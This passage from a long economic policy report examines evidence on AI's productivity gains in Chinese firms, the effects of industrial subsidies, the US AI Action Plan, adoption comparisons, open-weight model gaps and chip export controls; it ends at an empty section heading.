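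There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Jian and colleagues say the differences between adopters and other firms before adoption were close to zero and statistically insignificant. But their table shows a gap of about 18% four years before adoption, larger than the 11% they credit to AI.

The study's measure of AI is also unclear. The study describes it as a score that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the reported average (0.3643) and standard deviation (0.4812) can only occur together if nearly every firm scored exactly 0 or 1. The study therefore compares users with non-users. It counts over a third of company records since 2011 as AI use, but by MIIT's count, the share of larger manufacturers using AI passed 30% only in 2026.

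The size of the gain is hard to believe as well. Jian and colleagues calculate TFP from a firm's output after allowing for its materials, labour and capital. Suppose a factory sells goods for 100 million yuan and spends 75 million on materials, so its value added is 25 million. If sales rise 11% with no extra inputs, value added rises to 36 million, a gain of 44%. Inspection cameras and forecasting software are unlikely to have raised value added that much at so many companies.

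### What annual reports get wrong

Both Chinese studies rely partly on what companies write about AI. A company can mention AI because it uses it, sells it, plans to buy it or wants to please investors and officials. Another may run inspection cameras for years without mentioning them. Wording also changes with fashion, so a company that once called its software "automation" may now call it AI.

Misidentifying which firms use AI hides part of a real productivity gain. Suppose 30 of 100 firms use AI, and it makes each of them 5% more productive. A keyword search flags 30 firms, but only 15 of them use AI, and the search misses the other 15 users. AI then raises average productivity by 2.5% among the flagged firms and about 1.1% among the rest, so the measured effect is about 1.4% instead of 5%.

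Other errors create a false effect. If the 15 flagged firms that do not use AI are 10% more productive for some unrelated reason, the measured effect rises to 6.4%. Researchers can remove lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with its own past, but they can't easily remove the effect of a good year that brings both higher sales and a more ambitious annual report. Job adverts and accounts are harder to pad with fashionable words, which favours the mixed measure that Zeng and colleagues used.

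Listed companies are also unusual because they are large, can raise money easily, and can spread the cost of an AI system over many products. They produce only about 9% of China's value added, so results for them are weak evidence about smaller firms, such as a valve maker in Wenzhou. Research on American companies shows how much the sample can matter. McElheran and colleagues included many smaller manufacturers and found early productivity losses, while studies limited to listed American companies have had mixed results.

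Productivity estimates can also mislead because economists rarely know how many goods a firm made and instead adjust its sales for average prices in its industry. A firm that uses AI to cut its costs and then charges less than its rivals looks less productive than it is. This may matter a good deal in China, where price wars are common.

### More research, no clear gain in productivity

Studies of Made in China 2025 avoid the problem of measuring AI because they track what happened to firms that the government favoured. The plan also resembles AI Plus, with Beijing setting the goals and local officials and funds carrying them out. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) examined 1,657 listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2018.

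Beijing never published a list of the firms it supported, so the two economists searched annual reports for the plan's name. They found it in the reports of 718 manufacturers, checked the mentions by hand and concluded that these firms expected to benefit. They then compared how these firms and the other 939 changed over time. The ranges below are based on their published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the plan | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
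|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for innovation | +20% | +4% to +38% |
| All subsidies | −10% | −23% to +7% |
| Research spending as a share of sales | +0.45 points | +0.14 to +0.77 points |
| Sales per worker | −2.6% | −6.1% to +1.0% |
| TFP | +1.1% | −2.4% to +4.7% |

The favoured firms spent more on research, which averaged 3.86% of sales across the sample, but their productivity did not clearly improve. The data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of nearly 5%. When Branstetter and Li extended the period to 2021, the estimated gain in TFP rose only to 1.6%. They acknowledge that larger effects could take longer to appear.

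They found no clear increase in patents either, but this result is weak because the favoured firms' patenting already followed a different trend from other firms' before the plan, and some official programmes asked applicants to prove they held patents. SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the 2024 version of the two economists' study, adds that the favoured firms were already larger and spent more on research. The favoured firms received more innovation subsidies but no more money overall, so officials may have relabelled or redirected existing support.

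Made in China 2025 also coincided with great success in electric vehicles. That is consistent with the result, because an industry can win customers with subsidised capacity and low prices without raising its TFP. Research on Chinese shipbuilding, which Branstetter and Li review in a separate paper with Mengjia Ren, found that subsidies greatly increased output and world market share but did little for long-term profits or innovation.

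### Who receives the subsidies?

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) covers subsidies of all kinds. Chinese law has required listed companies to disclose government grants since 2007, and the total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The economists used a language model, with manual checks, to sort the grants by purpose.

They found that subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, and that the firms' productivity fell very slightly afterwards. Neither research grants nor grants for upgrading equipment were associated with later gains in TFP. The equipment grants are the closest to the money that Chongqing and Shanghai now offer factories for AI. Subsidies were associated with slightly higher employment in the year firms received them, which suggests that officials were also paying to protect jobs.

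Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. Officials may give money to firms already in trouble, which might have done even worse without it. But the paper's interviews suggest why many grants achieve little. Consultants and managers in three eastern cities described brokers who find subsidies, fill in the forms and take a share of the money. A firm can collect a grant this way without changing its plans. Brokers could easily do the same with smart-factory awards, since firms already rate themselves for the basic grade.

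*When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small and medium-sized technology firms listed on a separate Chinese stock market for younger companies. It examines whether each firm suits its location. A factory that needs a lot of machinery and few workers suits a region where capital is plentiful, because it can borrow and buy equipment cheaply there. It would be a poor fit for a poorer region with many workers and little capital.

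A one-standard-deviation improvement in fit with local strengths was associated with about 9% more patent applications. After 2015, this link disappeared in the industries that Made in China 2025 favoured. Firms in those industries borrowed more from banks but did not receive significantly more in direct subsidies. Hua and colleagues conclude that the plan steered credit in ways that overrode local strengths. The effect was strong only in 2015 and 2016, and they measured patents, not productivity.

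Robots and sensors need a lot of capital, so the same problem could arise if inland provinces copy the factories of Shanghai and Suzhou. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, which summarises research by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, reports that firms in cities that imitate other cities' industrial policies have lower revenue, profits and productivity. These cities are also less likely to fund research or adapt a policy to local conditions. Cities have copied compute vouchers from one another in much this way. Weaker cities may be more likely to copy, however, which could explain some of the difference in firms' results.

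### The cost to the whole economy

A subsidy can help the firm that receives it and still make the country poorer through misallocation, where capital and labour sit in firms that produce less with them than other firms would. Suppose cheap loans lead a favoured factory to buy a machine that adds 60,000 yuan a year to its output, while another factory could have used the machine to add 100,000 yuan but couldn't get a loan. The economy loses 40,000 yuan of output a year, even though the favoured factory has grown.

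Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Industrial Policy in China*, estimated these losses for all Chinese industrial policy. Using company accounts and land records, they estimated that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land together cost about 4% of GDP a year. They then used an economic model to estimate how far this support and other policies had moved resources away from their best use. Subsidies tended to make firms produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers made others produce too little. Together, these effects reduced TFP by about 1.2%.

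The 4% is a yearly cost, about 5.6 trillion yuan at 2025 GDP, but much of it is transferred from the state to firms rather than lost. The 1.2% is output lost because resources are in the wrong places. This misallocation lowers the level of productivity but does not take another 1.2% off growth each year. The estimate covers only misallocation, so it excludes any benefit from technology that the policies helped to create.

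In its yearly review of China's economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the IMF blames state-led investment and poorly targeted industrial policy for weakening productivity. It expects economic growth to slow from 5% in 2025 to 3.4% in 2030, partly because productivity will grow more slowly. But it also recommends spreading AI faster, so it shares China's goal while objecting to the tools China uses.

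### Has Chinese productivity recovered?

Xi Jinping has called a rise in total factor productivity the hallmark of "new productive forces", his term for growth led by technology. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* reports that new data show Chinese productivity rising again, but warns that the recovery may be more statistical than real.

Much of the dispute is about China's GDP figures. Economists often compare countries using the Penn World Table, an international database. Up to version 10.01, it used the economist Harry Wu's estimates of Chinese GDP, which show lower growth than the government's. Those estimates imply that growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slowed sharply after 2009. The newest version follows the official statistics much more closely, according to BBVA Research's *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth*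 (2026), so part of the improvement in measured TFP growth comes from the change of source.

Any error in measured GDP growth causes an equal error in estimated TFP growth. Suppose capital grows by 6% in a year, the workforce stays the same and capital has a weight of 0.4. Capital then accounts for 2.4 percentage points of GDP growth. If GDP is reported to have grown by 5%, estimated TFP growth is 2.6%, but if GDP really grew by 3.5%, TFP grew by only 1.1%.

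Either series would also reflect everything else that affected the economy, including the property slump and the 2022 lockdowns, so a recovery in total factor productivity would not prove that AI had caused it.

### How much could factory AI add?

A rough calculation shows how large the gains from AI would have to be. Manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of China's GDP. Suppose firms that use AI produce 30% of manufacturing output, and that each gets 5% more value added from the same capital and labour:

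0.25 × 0.30 × 5% = 0.375%

The economy's TFP would rise once, by 0.375%. The exact size of manufacturing matters little, since a manufacturing share of 27% would give 0.405%. The result depends more on how much of manufacturing output adopters produce and how much their productivity changes. If adopters were still in the early dip and each lost 2% of their productivity, TFP would fall by 0.15%. If they produced 90% of manufacturing output and gained 5%, TFP would rise by 1.1%.

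The adopters in the first example would each have to gain 16% to offset the 1.2% loss estimated by the IMF economists. That sets too high a bar for AI, because the 1.2% covers support for every industry. The government's 60 billion yuan AI fund equals about 1% of one year's support. If support for AI caused a tenth of that loss, adopters would need to gain only 1.6% to make up for it.

The studies of listed companies often measure productivity from sales, so these figures need converting before they can be compared. In a factory where materials take up three-quarters of sales, a 16% gain in value added is the same as a 4% rise in sales from the same inputs. The Made in China 2025 results were consistent with an effect from −2.4% to +4.7%, so the study could have missed a gain big enough to matter for the whole economy.

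The sum also leaves out some effects. A firm that uses AI to take customers from its rivals may report a large gain that the economy does not share. AI can also help plants that do not use it. McElheran and colleagues found higher output per worker at such plants when other plants in the same company had adopted AI. Suppliers and customers might also benefit from better parts and lower prices.

Services and the rest of the economy could matter more than any of these. If firms outside manufacturing adopted AI at the same rate and gained the same 5%, they would add 1.125% to TFP, three times as much as the factories. AI Plus covers those sectors too, but Chen and Rithmire describe a strategy focused mainly on the physical economy.

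Even a real gain from factories would be hard to find in national statistics, because a 0.375% gain spread over five years adds less than 0.08 percentage points to annual growth.

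## How does the American approach differ?

The Chinese government pushes AI into factories even though the gains may take years to appear. The American government has concentrated on making it easier for companies to build models and data centres, and has mostly left firms to decide whether to use AI.

### Clearing the way for data centres

President Trump released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan includes over 90 federal actions under three headings (innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security), according to Michele Hujber, writing for SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy.

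The infrastructure part of the plan deals with a shortage of electricity. According to Brian Chen's *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4% of the country's consumption, and forecasters expect them to use 426 by 2030. Trump signed orders on coal in April 2025, nuclear power in May and data centres in July, the last on the day he released the plan. The orders encourage agencies to use "categorical exclusions", which exempt a type of project from the environmental study that federal law normally requires. They also open federal land to private developers. In January 2025 Joe Biden had ordered agencies to lease land for AI, so opening federal land has had support from both parties.

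Trump signed another order that July to promote exports of American AI packages, which combine chips, cloud services and models. In Washington, "diffusion" has often meant this kind of spread abroad. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, for example, set export rules that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025.

Brian Chen describes Trump's AI policy as industrial policy, though many people call it deregulation. Companies that build data centres have plenty of capital, so the government offers them certainty about land, permits and power. Stargate, a $500 billion venture by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, plans to build up to 20 data centres without public funds. Its backers announced it at the White House.

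### Who pays for the boom?

The largest American technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The report also cites a projection that total AI-related investment in 2026 will reach close to $600 billion in the United States and over $1 trillion worldwide. These figures can't be compared to measure growth in spending, because the 2025 figure covers only a few companies.

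Beraja and colleagues traced $184 billion from Chinese government funds to AI-related firms over about a decade, using a very broad definition of AI. A handful of American companies spent more than twice as much in one year. The Chinese funds mostly bought shares, while the American companies bought buildings and chips. The Chinese figure also excludes spending by private companies in China.

American companies will have to earn this money back. J.P. Morgan estimated that $5 trillion of AI infrastructure worldwide would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products, indefinitely, to give investors a 10% return. An investment manager cited by the Congressional Research Service expects $7.5 trillion of spending from 2026 to 2030. At the same ratio, that spending would need nearly $1 trillion a year in revenue.

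The spending has already lifted American growth. According to Brian Chen, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that without investment in data centres and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of that year.

Furman's calculation removed the investment but probably not the imports that came with it, so it overstated the boom's importance. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on foreign chips and equipment, the project adds only $40 million to American output. Brian Chen thinks the long-term effects of generative AI on the economy and workers' output are unsettled.

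The two systems also share out decisions and losses differently:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company executives and investors, with federal help on land, permits and power | Beijing sets priorities, local governments turn them into targets, and firms choose projects |
| Who pays | Mostly large technology companies and their lenders | Firms, with help from local subsidies, state funds and state banks |
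| Who bears the loss | Shareholders and lenders first, then the wider economy if a crash spreads | Firms and their founders, public budgets, and state banks and enterprises |
| What counts as success | Stronger models, revenue and share prices | Numbers of users, agents and smart factories |

The American losses could spread because so much wealth now depends on AI. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The Congressional Research Service compares the boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, when investors put too much money into useful technologies. The crashes that followed sometimes hurt the rest of the economy.

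Ding wouldn't choose either side's measure of success, because neither a higher share price for a chip maker nor a certificate for a furniture factory makes the factory more productive.

### Which country uses more AI?

Three measures allow a rough comparison of adoption, though the figures for manufacturers use a different definition in each country.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
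| People aged 15 to 64 using generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Manufacturers using AI | About 23% of plants in 2021 | Over 30% of larger firms in mid-2026 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Almost 38,500 | 354,000 |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which ranks the United States 21st of 147 economies and China 69th, level with Guatemala and Peru. By the second quarter, American AI use had risen to 33.0% but the country was still 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

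Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, no matter how often they used it. It adjusts anonymous usage data for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The data come from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

This method is less reliable for China because Microsoft has limited coverage in parts of the country, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). China has about 970 million people of working age, so Microsoft's estimate of 16.4% implies roughly 160 million users. The Chinese count of more than 700 million is over four times as high and equals about half the population. If the Chinese count is right, generative AI use is more common in China than in the United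 States, and if Microsoft is right, it is about half as common. The Chinese count may include people who tried a chatbot once, but with estimates this far apart, the ranking is weak evidence that China is behind.

AI use varies widely within the United States. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports average use of 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. Counties with a high share of residents aged 18 to 24 average 28.6%, compared with 20.3% elsewhere, which Microsoft attributes to their colleges and universities. That fits Ding's emphasis on education, although young people may just be more willing to try new software wherever they live.

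The best American figure for AI use in factories comes from McElheran and colleagues, who worked with the Census Bureau. It is five years older than China's, and AI use has probably grown since. It also counts plants, while the Chinese figure counts firms and leaves out small ones. A company that uses AI in one of its four plants would count as one adopter out of one in China but one out of four in the United States. Using the Chinese definition for both countries would therefore raise the American share. The Chinese figure may be inflated, since a single trial may count as adoption. These figures therefore don't show which country's manufacturers use AI more.

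Surveys of American and other Western companies can be as imprecise as the Chinese planners' figure of over 80% for "key industries". Brian Chen notes that nearly eight in ten companies told the consultancy McKinsey that they used generative AI, and about as many reported no change in their profits. Both figures may be very poor measures of how much companies use AI in everyday work.

American robot installations rose by 12% in 2025, according to Xinhua, but remained far below China's. However, the United States has a little under 13 million manufacturing workers, while China has about 120 million if the self-employed are included. Each country installed about 30 new robots for every 10,000 of these workers, so China's lead comes almost entirely from the size of its manufacturing workforce.

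Robots go to different industries in the two countries. In the United States, carmakers bought 13,500 robots, over a third of the total, while electronics, metal and machinery, and food companies bought about 3,000 each, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In China, electronics companies bought the most. American food companies increased their purchases by 30% in the same year that Chinese ones cut theirs by 37%. One year doesn't establish a trend, but American robot sales are at least spreading beyond the traditional customers.

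### The federal government as shareholder

The Trump administration has also become an investor. By summer 2026, the federal government had announced 30 investments worth $26.7 billion in return for shares or the right to buy them. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, by Rebecca Patterson and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, discusses the count. The Commerce Department made 17 of the deals, the Defense Department seven, a federal development bank six and the Energy Department two. These total 32, perhaps because some deals involved two agencies.

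In the best-known deal, the government acquired 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025 and became its largest shareholder, using money that Congress had approved under Biden as grants for chip factories. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's shares rose by almost 400%, but the company cut about 15% of its staff. Mallaby pointed out that the deal looks like a success if the aim was to strengthen an American chip maker and a failure if it was to create jobs, and that the government has never made clear which it wanted.

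American proposals for public stakes in AI companies partly resemble Chinese practice. Private investors in China often follow the government into a company, perhaps because they expect it to win contracts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has offered the government 5% of his company, saying he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. Mallaby suspects he also wants to reassure investors that OpenAI will get government business. A Senate bill described by the Congressional Research Service would go much further, making certain AI companies hand over half their shares to a public fund.

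The scale and organisation are still very different. By 2025 Chinese guidance funds had invested around half of the 13 trillion yuan promised to them, or over $900 billion. The American total is about 3% of that. China has a five-year plan and a fund for each purpose, while four American agencies make deals in chips, minerals, nuclear energy, quantum computing and health care without a common strategy. Patterson noted that no single law authorises the American portfolio. The new stakes also have no end date, whereas the government sold the majority stakes it took in the insurer AIG and General Motors during the 2008 financial crisis within about five years.

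Most of these deals support suppliers of strategic goods, so they do little to spread AI to ordinary firms. The same is true of much Chinese investment, such as the national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek. As investors, the two governments differ less than their strategies suggest.

### Adoption in the Action Plan

The White House's Action Plan also covers AI adoption, with sections on enabling it in the economy, government and the Defense Department, and another on "next-generation manufacturing". The Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments and the National Science Foundation are to invest in robotics, drones and autonomous systems through existing grant programmes, according to the law firm McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. The Commerce Department is to bring companies together to find bottlenecks in the supply of robots and drones. Other measures would teach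 workers about AI and set up a federal hub to study its effect on jobs.

These aims overlap with those of MIIT's manufacturing plan, but the United States has much weaker means of carrying them out. Existing grant programmes already fund other things. The Action Plan has no national target for AI in factories and no compute vouchers, so a small American manufacturer would notice far less change than one in Changzhou. On the other hand, American officials' promotions do not depend on smart factory counts.

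In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Ryan Hass (2026) broadly contrasts private investment in the United States with state planning in China, and warns that talk of a race oversimplifies both countries' goals. The two approaches differ most clearly in who directs the money. The contrast is weaker in their goals, since both governments want strong models and widespread use of AI, and weaker still in actual use, where the United States may be level with China or ahead.

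### Should Washington promote adoption?

Hao Chen does not want the United States to copy China's investor-state, because the country lacks the institutions that make the model work. In his interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, he recommended that the government fund the use of AI as well as its supply. It could retrain workers, buy AI for public services and manufacturing, support robotics start-ups and form partnerships with allied manufacturing countries. He thinks there is still time to do this.

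A3, the American automation association, has a more detailed proposal. It wants a Federal Robotics Office and a national commission to coordinate policy, along with tax incentives, more technical training, updated safety standards and a requirement that the federal government buy American robots. The International Federation of Robotics credits China's success to the national robotics strategy the country adopted ten years ago. Both groups represent companies that would sell more robots under such a policy. The two countries also install robots at a similar rate per worker, which weakens the claim that the strategy explains China's numbers.

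Ritt Culbreth, a student fellow at Georgetown University, wants AI adoption to start with consumers. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (2026) proposes subsidies and tax credits for AI in everyday products, along with government services such as an assistant that helps people file their taxes. His argument is partly political. Over half of Americans fear that AI could cost someone in their household a job, and legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to pause data-centre construction. Culbreth thinks people would judge AI more fairly if they saw it do something useful for them. A tax assistant might do that, but another of his examples, a payment terminal that recognises a customer's smile, would add little to productivity.

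In *Diffuse and Democratize* (2026), Rai Masoud, also at Georgetown, proposes that the federal development bank finance data centres and cloud services in poorer countries, with conditions on privacy and transparency. He draws on Ding's account of how Britain tried and failed to keep its steam engineers from emigrating, and concludes that restrictions alone will not preserve an American lead. The financing could win customers for American companies, but it would not help American factories adopt AI.

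Opponents of a diffusion policy can argue that firms know their own plants better than officials do. A manager who buys an inspection system that does not work loses the company's money, so she has good reason to wait until the system suits the job. The early productivity losses at American plants that adopted AI support this argument, as do the poor results of Chinese equipment grants. American factories also had nearly twice as many robots per worker as Chinese ones in 2024, although the United States had no national robotics strategy.

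The argument against equipment subsidies is much stronger than the argument against training or common standards. A small company that trains a technician to adapt AI models may lose her to a competitor, so companies tend to train fewer people than the economy needs. The first factory in an industry to try a new system also loses money on mistakes that later ones can avoid. Markets handle both problems badly. The gap between metropolitan and rural counties also suggests that good American models will not reach everyone on their own.

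A3's proposals on training and safety standards fit this reasoning, but its proposed requirement to buy American robots does not. That requirement would help robot makers while leaving federal agencies with fewer machines to choose from and probably higher prices.

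## Has China given up the race for the strongest models?

China has not given up the race. The Chinese government puts spreading AI ahead of leading in models, but it still supports work on stronger ones, and China's best laboratories are only a few months behind the American leaders. China's apparent preference for spreading AI also partly reflects a shortage of chips.

### Stronger models in the official plans

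The AI Plus Opinions are mainly about using AI, but the State Council also asked for more basic research, new model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. It backed breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A cluster is a group of chips, often many thousands, wired together to work on one job. Large clusters can serve many users at once, but companies need them above all to train frontier models. The request for them therefore suggests that the government wants more than factory uses of AI such as inspection cameras.

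The 15th Five-Year Plan has similar aims. The planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and list high-performance AI chips among their goals for frontier science. They promise only feasibility studies for very large clusters.

The Plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a passage on algorithms. In EUCLERA's translation, the government encourages work on agents, embodied AI and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI." According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the Plan is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Seven months earlier, the State Council had left the term out of the AI Plus Opinions.

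The phrase has no definition, budget or deadline, and the next sentence returns to industry, where the planners want valuable applications to drive improvements in models. They also call for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science, again without a date. The Plan shows that Beijing wants research on AGI to continue, but not that it expects a race with a definite endpoint.

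Some Chinese companies are more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in February 2025 that it was the group's main objective. Such statements help companies recruit researchers and raise money, so the models they release are better evidence of their aims. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it compared the model with the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI and reported roughly equal results (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

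### How large is the gap?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index used in the paper with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

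The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. Customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's service since 23 October, and the lag was about 52 days if counted to that date. The three-month figure is therefore a snapshot, and the next release on either side could shrink or widen the gap.

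Other measures put the gap at four months or more. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its combined score, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a report, Mozilla also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

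The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an online post, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, which may explain part of the apparent catching-up. The post covers all open-weight models, not only Chinese ones, and predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap on private tests may now be smaller.

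None of these measures includes unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American laboratory used a model internally for five months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory did so for one month, a public gap of three months would be a real gap of seven. If the Chinese laboratory held its model back longer than the American one, the real gap would be smaller than the public one.

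### Open weights as a means of diffusion

Releasing a model's weights lets other firms build on it without paying for its training. A steelworks can run the model on its own servers and retrain it on the company's production records without sending them outside. Cloud companies can also host the same model and compete on price. To encourage more open releases, the State Council asked universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and to recognise them when assessing teaching staff.

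According to Willison, Moonshot already charges half what Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, at $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for input and $10 for output.

Large models are expensive to run even when their weights are free. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, many times what a single AI chip holds. Most factories would have to rent such a model or use a much smaller one.

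An American or Vietnamese manufacturer can download the same open weights as one in Changzhou, so good open models alone do not give Chinese factories an advantage. Any advantage has to come from other things Chinese firms have, such as data, engineers and suppliers.

### Export controls and their loosening

In October 2022, the American government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, later made a weaker one, the H20, to stay within the limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

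The US government then approved exports of stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200. Suppliers applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and officials approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. These three companies build large models and sell cloud services. The carmaker BYD got approval for 4,000 chips.

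*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by July 2026, according to congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

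Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, and Washington has moved to restrict this. A rule issued in November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Later that week, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, ABC News also reported. American policy now allows some direct sales while making indirect access harder.

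### Domestic chips

Hao Chen said in an interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of the country's AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50% three years later. He argued that the controls created a "sense of urgency" and convinced Chinese companies that they had to build their own technology. He also said DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and had not trained it on Nvidia hardware.

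*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites a similar figure for 2025 from the research firm TrendForce.

| Share of China's AI server market | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% | 23% |
| Foreign suppliers, such as Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |

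Counting the chips that internet companies design for themselves, the Chinese share was already 66% in 2025.

Market share can rise without much growth in supply. In a hypothetical market, Chinese suppliers sell 10 of 100 chips. Controls then cut foreign sales from 90 to 20, while Chinese sales double to 20. The Chinese share rises from 10% to 50%, but buyers get 40 chips instead of 100. The real Chinese market has not shrunk like this, but the example shows why we can't tell from a 50% share whether companies have enough chips.

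Other evidence suggests that they do not. Huawei had sold out of its Ascend 910C by August 2026, and Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). In September, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan for its newer Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months before. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Both companies need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly and had become scarce and expensive.

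Huawei has brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months, but it admits that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

The shortage affects diffusion as well as training, because factories use computing power every time they query a large model. Beijing's vouchers pay 40% of a firm's bill for Chinese-made computing, so a firm with a bill of 100,000 yuan pays 60,000. If rental prices rose by 50%, as they have for some cards, the bill would be 150,000 yuan and the firm would pay 90,000, losing most of the benefit of the subsidy.

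### Choice or necessity?

The timing suggests that China chose to focus on applying AI and was not forced into it by American chip controls. Beijing launched Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus seven years before those controls, and its interest in applying technology to industry is older than either programme. China also has a far larger manufacturing workforce than the United States, so it would have had good reason to put AI into factories even if its supply of chips had been unlimited.

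The laboratories' actions point more towards necessity. According to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Chinese developers released no flagship models from late July to late October 2026, only "Flash" models, which prioritise speed and low cost. American companies released several flagships over the same period. The commentary lists limited computing power and money among the Chinese developers' handicaps. Chen also thinks that American policy has slowed the leading Chinese laboratories.

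Small, cheap models suit factories, but companies also build them when they cannot get enough chips for large ones. Suppliers asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, which suggests that Chinese companies would build more of both if they could. The government's preference for diffusion looks like a choice, while scarce chips probably explain much of the gap between Chinese and American models. More American chips would test whether the preference is real. If it is, Beijing would probably keep funding AI Plus even when its laboratories have all the computing power they want.

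### Is it enough to follow?

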